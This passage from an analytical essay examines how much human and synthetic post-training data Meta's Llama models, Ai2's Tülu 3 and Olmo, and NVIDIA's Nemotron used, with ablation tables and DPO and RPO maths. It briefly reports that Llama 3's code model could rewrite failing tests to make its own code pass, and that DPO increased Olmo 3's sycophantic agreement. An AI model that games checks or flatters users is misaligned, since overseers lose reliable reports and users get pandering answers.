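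Raters in the human evaluation also agreed less when two assistants had similar win rates, as with the 70B Llama and ChatGPT, than when one was clearly better. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 means perfect agreement.

A rough calculation shows how much this could reduce the value of a label. Suppose that each pair has a better answer and that the annotator picks the wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$. The label then provides at most this much information about which answer is better, in bits:

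$$I(\varepsilon) = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

If labels are wrong 10% of the time on clear pairs and 40% of the time on near ties, a label provides 0.53 bits on a clear pair and 0.03 bits on a near tie. About 18 labels on near ties would then carry as much information as one on a clear pair. These error rates are invented, but they show why the last batch, though 45 times the size of the first, could have contained much less than 45 times the information.

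Later labels also had an advantage because they covered the current assistant's answers. The value of another 100,000 comparisons therefore depended on how clear the choices were and how recent the answers were, and Meta didn't measure the two effects separately.

### Llama 3's six rounds

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the next generation, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. Post-training again alternated between collecting data and training, this time for six rounds, but Meta replaced PPO with DPO. It had tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and gave better results, especially at following precise instructions.

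In each round, annotators compared answers from two different models. They could then improve their chosen answer by editing it or telling the model what to change. For some prompts, this produced a ranking of three answers, with the edited one on top. Meta trained a reward model on the comparisons from every round so far. The best recent assistant generated 10 to 30 answers to each human-written prompt, and the reward model picked one. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers and other demonstrations, then applied DPO.

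For DPO, the Llama 3 team mainly used the latest comparisons, because older ones involved answers that the current policy was less likely to write. The team also discarded near ties, which Meta had kept in the reward model's training data for Llama 2. Both the reward model and DPO trained only on pairs where the annotator had marked the chosen answer as "better" or "significantly better". Meta therefore trained the final Llama 3 policy directly on fewer comparisons than it bought, but it didn't report either number.

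Meta published only each category's share of the data.

| Category | Share of comparisons | Share of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Exam-like questions | – | 8.1% |
| Long documents | – | 0.1% |

Code, reasoning and tools made up 36% of the demonstrations but only 13% of the comparisons. This may be because a developer can often check such answers automatically, whereas evaluating general chat depends more on human judgment. The shares also depend on whether one counts examples or tokens. Examples with long documents make up 0.1% of the demonstrations but roughly 5% of their tokens, because they average about 38,000 tokens each.

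The 0.1% share of synthetic long-document examples is one of the few amounts the team chose by controlled tests. Fine-tuning on short examples alone significantly damaged the model's ability to handle long documents, and adding this share gave the best balance between short and long tasks. As in Dong and colleagues' experiments, preserving an ability the model already had took very little data.

Meta's April 2024 model card for the first Llama 3 models reports over 10 million human-annotated examples, alongside public instruction datasets. That is about seven times the number of Llama 2 comparisons, but the units may differ because the card doesn't define an example. The Llama team split each conversation into one example per turn, so a four-turn conversation could count as four examples. LLM Reference's *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct*, a third-party listing, gives 25 million synthetic examples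 for the July 2024 model.

Few of the demonstrations had human-written answers. Scialom told the podcast Latent Space in July 2024 that there were basically none, but the Llama 3 paper mentions small amounts of human-curated data, and people wrote 2.4% of the multilingual demonstrations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same shift across the field, with strong models now producing better demonstrations at scale than most human writers can, apart from some exceptions in the hardest reasoning problems. It describes the evidence on synthetic preference labels as more mixed.

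### Filtering model-written answers

Because Meta relied on model-written answers, it had to do more work to remove bad ones. Early data had too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, which the team deleted or reduced with simple rules. They then scored each example's quality with both the reward model and a Llama model that followed written criteria. The two often disagreed, and the team kept examples that either one rated highly. They removed near-duplicates much as Deita does, ranking similar examples by quality times difficulty. The final mixture repeated some of the best sources several times and used only part of others.

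Strict filtering could make the model worse. For code, a Llama model gave each answer one point for correctness and one for style, and the team at first kept only answers with both points. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many of the hardest prompts. The team brought those prompts back by revising their answers until they passed. Chen and colleagues' filter on Alpaca had a similar flaw, removing most of the coding examples.

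### 2.7 million synthetic code examples

The Llama 3 team generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for code. About 1.2 million covered tasks such as explaining, documenting and debugging code. For example, a model explained a piece of code and then rebuilt the code from its explanation alone. Llama 3 scored how well the result matched the original, and the team kept the examples with the best scores. Other examples translated programs from common languages such as Python into less common ones such as PHP, which significantly improved the model's coding in those languages.

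About a million more examples came from a process that ran the code. Llama 3 wrote programming problems based on random code snippets, solved them, and wrote tests for its solutions. Software checked each solution for errors and ran the tests. If anything failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. Meta trained only on conversations whose solutions eventually passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. The model could also change a failing test to suit its code, so passing didn't guarantee that a solution was right.

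The team added these checks after a disappointing experiment. The 8B and 70B models had improved significantly when trained on a larger model's answers, but the 405B model gained nothing from its own and sometimes got worse. Some simple mathematics helps to explain why. If a model trains on answers it has just sampled from itself, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

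The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the updates from training a model on its own unfiltered answers cancel out on average. More samples don't help, and a finite sample adds noise. Suppose the developer keeps only answers that pass a test, and the model passes with probability $P_\theta$. The average update is then $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$, which raises the chance of passing. The test provides information that the unfiltered answers lack. Rejection sampling works the same way, with the reward model in place of the test.

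Meta's procedure was more complicated than this, since each round fine-tuned the pretrained model afresh on a mixture of data. The team also didn't publish scores with and without the checks, so it is unknown how much they helped. Still, the result suggests a limit on synthetic data. A model may learn nothing from a million of its own answers if they are unchecked, even though it can learn a great deal from a million written by a stronger model.

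### Smaller gains with more data and larger models

Meta also dropped the margin term for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the preference data grew. The term had factored the strength of annotators' preferences into the training of Llama 2's reward models. In the original test, it raised accuracy on Meta's helpfulness comparisons from 62.5% to 63.0%. The larger of two margins helped most on pairs with a strong preference, raising accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%, but slightly lowered accuracy on near ties.

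One explanation is that a reward model with enough comparisons can learn from them which answers are much better. But Llama 3's reward model also no longer trained on near ties, which left only two of the four strength ratings and made the margin less useful. In either case, the change shows diminishing returns to extra detail in each label, but it doesn't show that additional comparisons had stopped helping.

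A test during pretraining gives clearer evidence that the same data can help a small model more than a large one. The team added the GSM8K and MATH training problems to the final phase of pretraining. The 8B model's scores on held-out problems rose by 24.0% for GSM8K and 6.4% for MATH, while the 405B model's gains were negligible. The finished 405B model solves 96.8% of GSM8K problems, so it had little room to improve there. It solves only 73.8% of MATH problems, so lack of room to improve is a less likely explanation for that result.

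### Llama 4 and the removal of easy examples

Meta cut its demonstrations sharply for Llama 4. According to *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta used Llama models to judge how difficult the examples were and "removed more than 50% of our data tagged as easy". This could mean more than half of the easy examples or more than half of all the data. The second reading is more likely, because Meta later says it removed 95% of the SFT data for Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters, compared with 50% for smaller models.

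According to Meta, too much SFT and DPO can make a model explore less during reinforcement learning, which lowers its accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta therefore used a light round of SFT on the harder examples, then reinforcement learning on medium and hard prompts, and finally a light round of DPO. It attributed a "step change in performance" to the careful choice of harder prompts for reinforcement learning.

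Meta gave no scores for models trained with and without the removed examples, and Behemoth was still in training when the company described its recipe. The newsletter Understanding AI later called the Llama 4 release a stumble, though there is no evidence that the smaller SFT dataset was the cause. Even if the pruning helped, the discarded demonstrations might still have improved a model that received only SFT, while holding back one that was about to learn from its own attempts at hard problems.

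## Tülu 3 and Olmo: controlled tests on open data

Nobody outside Meta can test whether removing easy demonstrations helped Llama 4, because the data are private. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues noted that none of the 50 top-ranked models on Arena had public post-training data. The Allen Institute for AI, where most of that team worked, published the datasets and training code for its Tülu and Olmo models, along with a copy of each model after every stage of training.

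Anyone with enough computing power can therefore remove part of the data, retrain the model and measure what changes. The data can also be used to study other questions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) post-trained models with Olmo 3's recipe, using 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 comparisons, to study how pretraining on text about AI affects alignment.

### The Tülu 3 demonstrations

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Lambert and colleagues first looked for skills on which Llama 3.1, trained on their older Tülu 2 data, lagged behind the best models. For each skill, they built a specialized dataset and trained a model on it alone to estimate how high the score on that skill could go. They then combined these datasets and adjusted the mixture over several rounds.

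| Kind of demonstration | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 36% |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15% |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12% |
| Safety and declining requests | 110,983 | 12% |
| Knowledge, science and tables | 104,982 | 11% |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 11% |
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | 3% |

About 285,000 of these are "persona" examples. For each one, a model received a short description of a person, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, and wrote a problem to suit that person. Using about 250,000 descriptions helped keep the problems from repeating. Most of the chat data came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

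The 8B model averaged 60.1 over 12 tests with the new mixture, up from 48.3 with the Tülu 2 data. Many of the answers in the new mixture also came from newer and better models, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of quantity.

### From a tenth of the data to all of it

To measure the effect of quantity separately, Lambert and colleagues trained on samples of different sizes from the final mixture, keeping its proportions the same. The average score rose with sample size up to the full mixture. Scores rose a great deal on GSM8K but fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The team stopped at 939,344 demonstrations because it had set aside other prompts for preference training, so the dataset's size doesn't show where the gains level off.

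*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, using about 100,000 of the demonstrations and then all of them.

| Test | Base model | 100,000 | All 939,344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 12.5 | 66.0 | 74.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 50.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 34.8 | 50.6 | 58.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 6.0 | 10.5 | 12.3 |
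| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.0 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 46.5 | 42.3 | 39.1 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 45.2 | 50.8 | 46.4 |
| Average of 14 tests | 41.7 | 48.1 | 50.3 |

The first 100,000 demonstrations added 6.3 points to the average, and the other 840,000 added 2.3. IFEval, GSM8K and two versions of HumanEval alone would have raised the average by more than 2.3 points in that second step, but several other scores fell. The BigBench-Hard score dropped at each step and ended seven points below the base model's. An average with fewer math and coding tests could have shown no gain from the last 840,000 examples.

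Training on the full dataset also took about nine times as many updates. Lambert and colleagues found no further improvement beyond two passes over the Tülu 2 data, so longer training alone is unlikely to explain the gains. But a dataset a tenth the size might have benefited more from extra passes.

### Removing one kind of demonstration

Lambert and colleagues also retrained the 8B model several times, each time leaving out one part of the mixture.

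| Data left out | Average | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| WildChat | 58.9 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Safety data | 58.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Persona data | 58.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Mathematics data | 58.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

Removing one kind of data mostly lowered scores on the skill it taught. Without the safety data, the safety score dropped by 18 points, and no other score moved by more than two. This drop accounts for about 1.5 points of the 2.1-point fall in the average. Leaving out the mathematics data, over a third of the mixture, lowered the two mathematics scores by 12 and 8 points but barely affected most of the others.

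The persona results show how much the return depends on what else is in the mixture. Removing the persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19 points, although the persona examples written for precise instructions make up only 3% of the mixture. Those examples match the test very closely, covering 25 kinds of requirement that IFEval tests. By contrast, removing about 220,000 persona examples for mathematics lowered the MATH score by only 1.4 points, and GSM8K rose slightly, so the remaining 114,000 mathematics examples were nearly enough by themselves.

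The drops of 1.2 to 2.1 points are well outside the variation between training runs of the 8B model. Lambert and colleagues trained that model with five random seeds, which set chance elements of training such as the order of the examples, and the averages ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. The published model is the best of the five runs, but this is too small an advantage to explain the drops. For the 70B model, three seeds gave averages from 70.0 to 72.6, so a two-point difference between single runs could easily be luck.

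### Which comparisons helped Tülu 3

For each comparison, the Tülu 3 pipeline drew four answers to a prompt from a pool of models. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the chosen answer, and a random lower-rated one became the rejected answer. The team then trained the SFT model on these pairs with a version of DPO that adjusts for answer length.

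Scores on several tests rose as the number of unique prompts grew. Generating as many as 383,000 pairs from the same 64,000 prompts did not raise scores, and it slightly lowered those on GSM8K and AlpacaEval. Prompts new to the model worked slightly better than the same number of prompts it had seen during SFT. Including answers from the model being trained also worked better than using only answers from other models. The choice of judge made little difference. When five different judges rated answers to the same 10,000 prompts, the average test scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3.

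However, new prompts didn't always help. Adding WildChat prompts that the model had not seen in SFT lowered the average score of the best trial mixture that Lambert and colleagues list from 62.3 to 61.6. Persona comparisons for mathematics and coding did not improve those skills and slightly lowered the average. Only the persona comparisons for precise instructions improved the skill they targeted.

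The final mixtures have 271,409 preference pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B, and share 251,519 of them. The 70B mixture adds 82,783 unused WildChat prompts and leaves out the 19,890 persona comparisons. Preference training raised the 8B model's average score from 60.6 to 64.7 and the 70B model's from 72.6 to 76.2. The 8B averages come from slightly different test settings than those in the removal table. The 8B model's AlpacaEval score rose from 12.4 to 33.5, but its safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2.

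The new mixtures improved the 8B model by 1.8 points more than UltraFeedback, the older public dataset, and the 70B model by 3.3 points more. Lambert and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback helped the 70B model less because most of the dataset's answers came from weaker models. The advantage therefore comes partly from newer answers, not only from having several times as many pairs.

### Larger datasets for Olmo

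Unlike with Tülu 3, the institute also pretrains Olmo's base model and publishes the pretraining data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how Olmo 2 reused the Tülu 3 recipe with a few changes. The developers tried leaving out all multilingual demonstrations because they had not pretrained the model for multilingual use. They also built separate comparison sets for the 7B and 13B models, using answers from earlier versions of each. For the 1B and 32B models, they removed synthetic prompts that mentioned a date cutoff, after noticing that these prompts were associated with models inventing cutoff dates.

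*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger collection of data. The team trained two kinds of assistant: Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. The last column gives the number of prompts for reinforcement learning, most of which have answers that software can check.

| Model | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Reinforcement learning prompts |
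|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 939,344 | 271,409 | 29,946 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2,268,468 | 200,000 | 104,869 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | 171,950 |

The number of demonstrations more than doubled between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, but the number of comparisons did not grow. Some of the added demonstrations repeat the same problems. The largest source for Olmo 3 Think has 752,997 mathematics demonstrations but only about 47,000 different problems, because each problem has 16 solutions.

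The Instruct model was trained on more demonstrations than the table shows, because the team started from the Think model, which had already been fine-tuned on more than two million reasoning demonstrations. In a test on an earlier version, this first stage raised the Instruct model's average from 44.5 to 47.8. MATH rose from 60.3 to 65.9 and coding also improved, but the chat benchmark AlpacaEval was almost unchanged, moving from 27.0 to 27.1.

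To choose the Instruct data, Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 demonstrations and added one kind of data at a time, up to 100,000 more demonstrations. Adding WildChat produced the highest average, up from 29.0 to 30.9, and raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2. Mathematics data raised MATH from 6.6 to 14.2 but lowered IFEval from 61.7 to 54.0. Skills interfered with one another more here than in the Tülu 3 removal tests, possibly because a single addition made up as much as half of the training data.

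### A peak in the number of comparisons

Ettinger and colleagues tested how many preference pairs to use in training Olmo 3. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more pairs didn't help or lowered the scores. The score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was still rising when the other two began to fall. The team concluded that no single number of pairs suits every skill, and tried several dataset sizes for each final model.

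The falling scores may not conflict with Tülu 3, where more unique prompts kept helping. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the drop to too much optimization, and a model that makes one pass over a larger set also receives more updates, so the extra pairs themselves may have been good. Their pairs also had a much wider gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers than Tülu 3's, which could make scores peak sooner, although the team didn't test this explanation.

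### The gap between chosen and rejected answers

Answers that no longer helped Olmo 3 Think as demonstrations were still useful in preference pairs. The team took every chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and every rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, without using a judge to compare them. The fine-tuned 7B model averaged 70.3 before preference tuning. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5, although Qwen3 32B itself scored 83.2. DPO on the pairs raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9.

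Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had introduced this method a few months earlier in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* and tested it on Tülu 3. They kept the prompts and the fine-tuned 8B model but replaced the answers, using Qwen 2.5 3B to write the chosen ones and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write the rejected ones. The original comparisons had raised the 8B model's average over 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.0, and the new ones raised it to 63.4. The 3B model itself averages only 57.5, hardly better than the 8B model before this training. The method also avoids the GPT-4o ratings, which cost about $10,000.

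A smaller experiment shows that DPO can push a model past both answers in a preference pair. Llama 3.2 3B originally averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading.

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. The student has parameters $\theta$ and labels random points $x$ as 0 or 1. A better teacher supplies the chosen label $y_c$ and a worse teacher the rejected label $y_r$. Raising the probability of the first relative to the second gives this update:

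$$\nabla_\theta\big[\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]=(y_c-y_r)\,x$$

The student's own prediction cancels, so the update doesn't depend on how good the student is. If the points follow a standard normal distribution, the average update is proportional to $\hat\theta_c-\hat\theta_r$, where $\hat\theta_c$ and $\hat\theta_r$ are the teachers' parameters scaled to length 1. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the teachers' parameters and the correct ones, so that a higher cosine means a more accurate teacher. The average update's component along the correct parameters is then proportional to $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate.

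The rest of the update carries the teachers' errors. With many parameters, these rarely line up with the student's own errors, so moderate training helps. But the updates never shrink, so the teachers' errors dominate if training goes on too long. This would fit the peak in the Olmo 3 curves only loosely, because DPO does make smaller updates on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

Geng and colleagues built 21 preference datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, to test how large the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers should be. Final scores rose with the average gap until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o, then leveled off. Tülu 3's comparisons were already past that point. But pairs that preferred the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model left the student model worse than before. The researchers suggest that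 DPO had taught it to avoid answers better than its own.

Ettinger and colleagues ran into a related problem when they updated the Tülu pipeline for Olmo 3 Instruct. The table shows averages over nine tests.

| Comparisons | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Olmo 2 comparisons | 55.5 |
| Newer models and a newer GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, always including answers from weak models | 56.3 |
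| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Judged and Qwen pairs combined | 60.4 |

Using better models and a better judge didn't improve results at first, probably because even the rejected answers were good. Making the rejected answers worse added two points. Combining the two kinds of pairs gave the best result, but about two thirds of its lead over the Qwen pairs alone came from one test, BigBench-Hard.

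These averages from the developers' main tests do not measure sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement that panders to the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of such agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. The rate was higher after training on the Qwen pairs alone, which cost the least to make, than after training on the judged pairs alone.

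### Smaller mixtures that score higher

Djuhera and colleagues tried to improve on Tülu 3's demonstrations by combining them with SmolTalk, another open dataset. SmolTalk has about 1.1 million examples, and 70% of them have several turns, while 95% of Tülu 3's have only one. The team used Llama 3.3 70B to label each example's task type and prompt quality, and also scored the answers.

Keeping only the best-rated examples didn't work well in a first trial because it removed many requests for information and advice that helped teach instruction following. The team relaxed the thresholds for these requests and produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples. The table compares average scores on 14 tests for about a tenth of each dataset and for the full dataset.

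| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, a tenth | Llama 3.1 8B, whole | SmolLM2 1.7B, a tenth | SmolLM2 1.7B, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 33.7 | 35.2 |
| SmolTalk | 48.9 | 51.4 | 34.3 | 35.5 |
| TuluTalk | 48.6 | 51.6 | 34.2 | 35.9 |

With Llama, TuluTalk beat the Tülu 3 mixture by 1.3 points using 14% fewer examples. Its lead over SmolTalk was only 0.2 points, less than the variation between seeds that Lambert and colleagues found for their 8B model. The TuluTalk team had also revised its selection rules after seeing results on the same tests, which may slightly inflate TuluTalk's scores.

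Quantity still mattered after the selection. Training on all of TuluTalk instead of a tenth of it added 3.1 points for Llama, slightly more than the same change added for either of the original datasets. TuluTalk is often a fair example of getting more from less data, but the experiment also shows that enlarging a dataset of better examples can keep improving results up to 800,000 examples.

The group's next paper, *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), applied the approach to comparisons. It first trained the same fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on five open preference datasets. The model's average score rose from 50.1 to 54.0 with Tülu 3's comparisons and to 51.4 with UltraFeedback. A dataset of coding comparisons raised the average only to 50.2, but it raised the HumanEval score from 57.9 to 70.7, a larger gain than Tülu 3's comparisons produced.

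The researchers then had a separate reward model score both answers in every pair. In four of the five datasets, including Tülu 3's, its scores matched the labels on only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some mismatches must be the reward model's mistakes, but the paper reports that wrongly ordered pairs are common and reduce performance.

The team used these scores, along with labels for each prompt's quality and type, to select pairs from all five sources for UltraMix. It has about 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than Tülu 3's mixture, and the paper reports higher scores on key benchmarks. Since UltraMix also draws on the four other datasets, its higher scores don't show that 190,000 of Tülu 3's own comparisons would do as well as all 271,409.

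## Nemotron: few human labels and millions of synthetic examples

Meta bought more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2. About a year later, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct using only about 20,000 human-annotated examples. Half were demonstrations, and the other half were HelpSteer2 ratings used to train its reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Models generated over 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training. The main datasets total about 1.46 million examples, so 20,000 would be about 1.4% of them.

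### From 20,000 annotations to more than a million examples

NVIDIA first used Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open assistant from Mistral, to write prompts. Mixtral listed broad topics and then subtopics, and NVIDIA added some that people had collected, for a total of 3,000. Mixtral wrote questions and writing tasks about each topic, then made them more specific because its first drafts were very short. It wrote mathematics and coding prompts from 17,000 mathematical keywords and 12,000 Python keywords. Other prompts paired a web document with a task, such as summarizing it, or added a requirement that software can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs.

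NVIDIA also used real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. When Mixtral answered the real and synthetic prompts, the reward model rated its answers to the synthetic ones more helpful on average. NVIDIA took this as a sign that the synthetic prompts were easier. A large synthetic dataset may therefore contain fewer hard requests than its size suggests.

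To turn prompts into dialogues, a model played both the user and the assistant for three turns. Its instructions gave the simulated user a personality, and the team deleted polite remarks such as thanks. The reward model then scored each dialogue, and the team dropped dialogues that scored below a threshold. This step got more use out of the human ratings, because a reward model trained on 10,000 of them can score any number of new examples.

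To create comparisons, NVIDIA had several intermediate models answer each prompt. If the prompt had an answer key or a requirement that software could check, a correct answer was labeled as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. For other prompts, a language model at first judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and the team kept only pairs with consistent verdicts. NVIDIA later switched to the reward model, which was much more accurate on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs. The language model was right on only 54% of them, little better than guessing.

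### Scores after each training stage

The developers split supervised fine-tuning into two stages because training on every skill at once caused conflicts, especially between coding tasks. The first stage was one pass over 800,000 coding demonstrations. One model had produced these by repeatedly altering a small number of good seed problems, and another had checked the results. The second stage was three passes over 200,000 general demonstrations, with a small share of the coding examples mixed in to limit forgetting.

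Preference training began with DPO on 160,000 comparisons. DPO tended to lower the probability of both answers in a pair, even when the chosen one was good, so the team added an SFT loss on the chosen answers. The team then ran three rounds of a new method, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), on 300,000 comparisons.

RPO uses the size of the reward model's preference as well as its direction. Let $g$ be the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and let $\Delta$ be the same difference in the policy's implied rewards. The loss is

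$$L_{\text{RPO}} = \sigma(g)\log\frac{\sigma(g)}{\sigma(\Delta)} + \big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(g)}{1-\sigma(\Delta)}$$

The derivative of the RPO loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)-\sigma(g)$, which is zero when $\Delta = g$. The DPO derivative is $\sigma(\Delta)-1$, which never reaches zero. If the reward model scores the chosen answer only 0.2 higher, RPO stops once the policy's implied preference for that answer is 55%, while DPO keeps raising it toward 100%. RPO is therefore less likely to teach the policy to avoid a rejected answer that was nearly as good.

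| Stage | Dataset size | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code SFT | 800,000 | 6.79 | 72.2 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 46.4 |
| General SFT | 200,000 | 7.99 | 78.3 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 160,000 | 7.90 | 78.4 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| RPO, round 1 | 300,000 | 8.21 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| RPO, round 2 | 300,000 | 8.31 | 78.6 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| RPO, round 3 | 300,000 | 8.22 | 78.7 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

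The coding stage raised the HumanEval score from the base model's 57.3 to 70.7. The general stage used a quarter as many examples but improved every other score in the table, though the HumanEval score fell by about four points.

The largest gain during preference training was on IFEval, from 61.7 to 78.2 in the first round of RPO. For that round, the team changed the method, nearly doubled the dataset and relaxed the quality filter, so the scores don't show which change mattered most. Some training prompts also took their requirements from IFEval's own templates. NVIDIA's statement that RPO improved every measure is true of the three rounds together, but HumanEval fell by four problems in the second round and MT-Bench fell slightly in the third.

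Meta reported using over 10 million human-annotated examples for Llama 3 70B Instruct. The finished Nemotron model scored higher than Llama on Arena Hard (54.2 to 41.1) and slightly higher on MT-Bench, but lower on HumanEval (73.2 to 81.7). Nemotron also has nearly five times as many parameters, so these results don't establish how many human labels a synthetic label can replace.

### Each assistant as the next one's teacher

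NVIDIA ran this process more than once while it was still pretraining the base model. It first trained an unfinished version of the 340B model on data from Mixtral, and the resulting assistant was better than Mixtral. That assistant then generated the data for a later version of the base model. The developers concluded that a model can become better than the one that generated its training data.

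The first student had a better base model than its teacher, though, and the reward model had removed many of the teacher's weaker answers. NVIDIA credits both stronger base models and better data, and gives no scores for repeated rounds on a fixed base model. ALMA kept its base model fixed, and its rounds of self-generated data added little. The Nemotron result is good evidence that a weaker assistant can draw out the abilities of a stronger base model, but much weaker evidence that an assistant can keep improving on its own output.

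### From Nano to Nemotron 3.5

The number of demonstrations grew to over 18 million in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The paper describes a mixture-of-experts model with 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active at a time. The developers sized each dataset by roughly how much data the model needed to perform best when trained on that task alone. They repeated small datasets many times and large ones only a few times. This method allows for differences in how skills improve with more data, but it can't account for the interference that Dong and colleagues found when they trained skills together.

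Nano's fine-tuning ran for 13,000 steps, each with 64 sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. The total is at most about 213 billion tokens, or about 280,000 times the number in LIMA's thousand demonstrations.

The next model was nearly four times as large but trained on fewer examples. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports just over 7 million demonstrations for a 120-billion-parameter model, with a much larger share of them for agents. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on at most about 70 billion tokens, a third of Nano's maximum. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two later models that reuse many of Ultra's problems. The table lists the published sizes, and a dash means there is no figure for that purpose.

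| Purpose | Nano (December 2025) | Super (April 2026) | Ultra (June 2026) | 3.5 Super (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | – | – | 3.7 million | Ultra's problems, new answers |
| Formal proofs | 300,000 | Same as Nano | – | – |
| Competitive programming | – | – | 3.5 million | Ultra's problems, new answers |
| Chip design | – | – | 1.2 million | – |
| Code for graphics chips | 21,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | – |
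| Agents: customer service | 15,588 | 279,116 | – | – |
| Agents: general tool use | – | 1.5 million | – | – |
| Agents: command line | – | 84,864 | 370,000 | – |
| Agents: images and video | – | – | – | 14,169 for video |
| Chat | – | Same as Nano | – | Refreshed with newer models |
| Safety | – | 45,000 | 135,000 | Mostly Ultra's, with additions |

Agent data grew the most. Customer-service conversations increased 18-fold between Nano and Super, and the number of subject areas they covered rose from five to 838. Command-line demonstrations more than quadrupled between Super and Ultra.

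Safety data tripled between Super and Ultra, entirely through translation. The English set stayed at about 45,000 examples, and the team added about 15,000 in each of six other languages, covering the same kinds of request. It translated each added example back into English and discarded the 10–15% per language that had drifted too far from the original.

Some of the other large counts also come from few original ideas. NVIDIA built Super's 366,243 financial questions and answers from 565 questions by experts, about 650 for each. The team applied every question to different large American companies and years from 2019 to 2024, then had a model rephrase the resulting questions. For each question, a larger model picked the best of five candidate answers. This gives a model practice with many company filings, but with far fewer than 366,243 kinds of financial analysis.

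When NVIDIA trained Super in a single stage, the model became markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short answer. The team fixed this with a second stage that gave every conversation equal weight regardless of length, unlike Tülu 3's training.

### More passes or reinforcement learning

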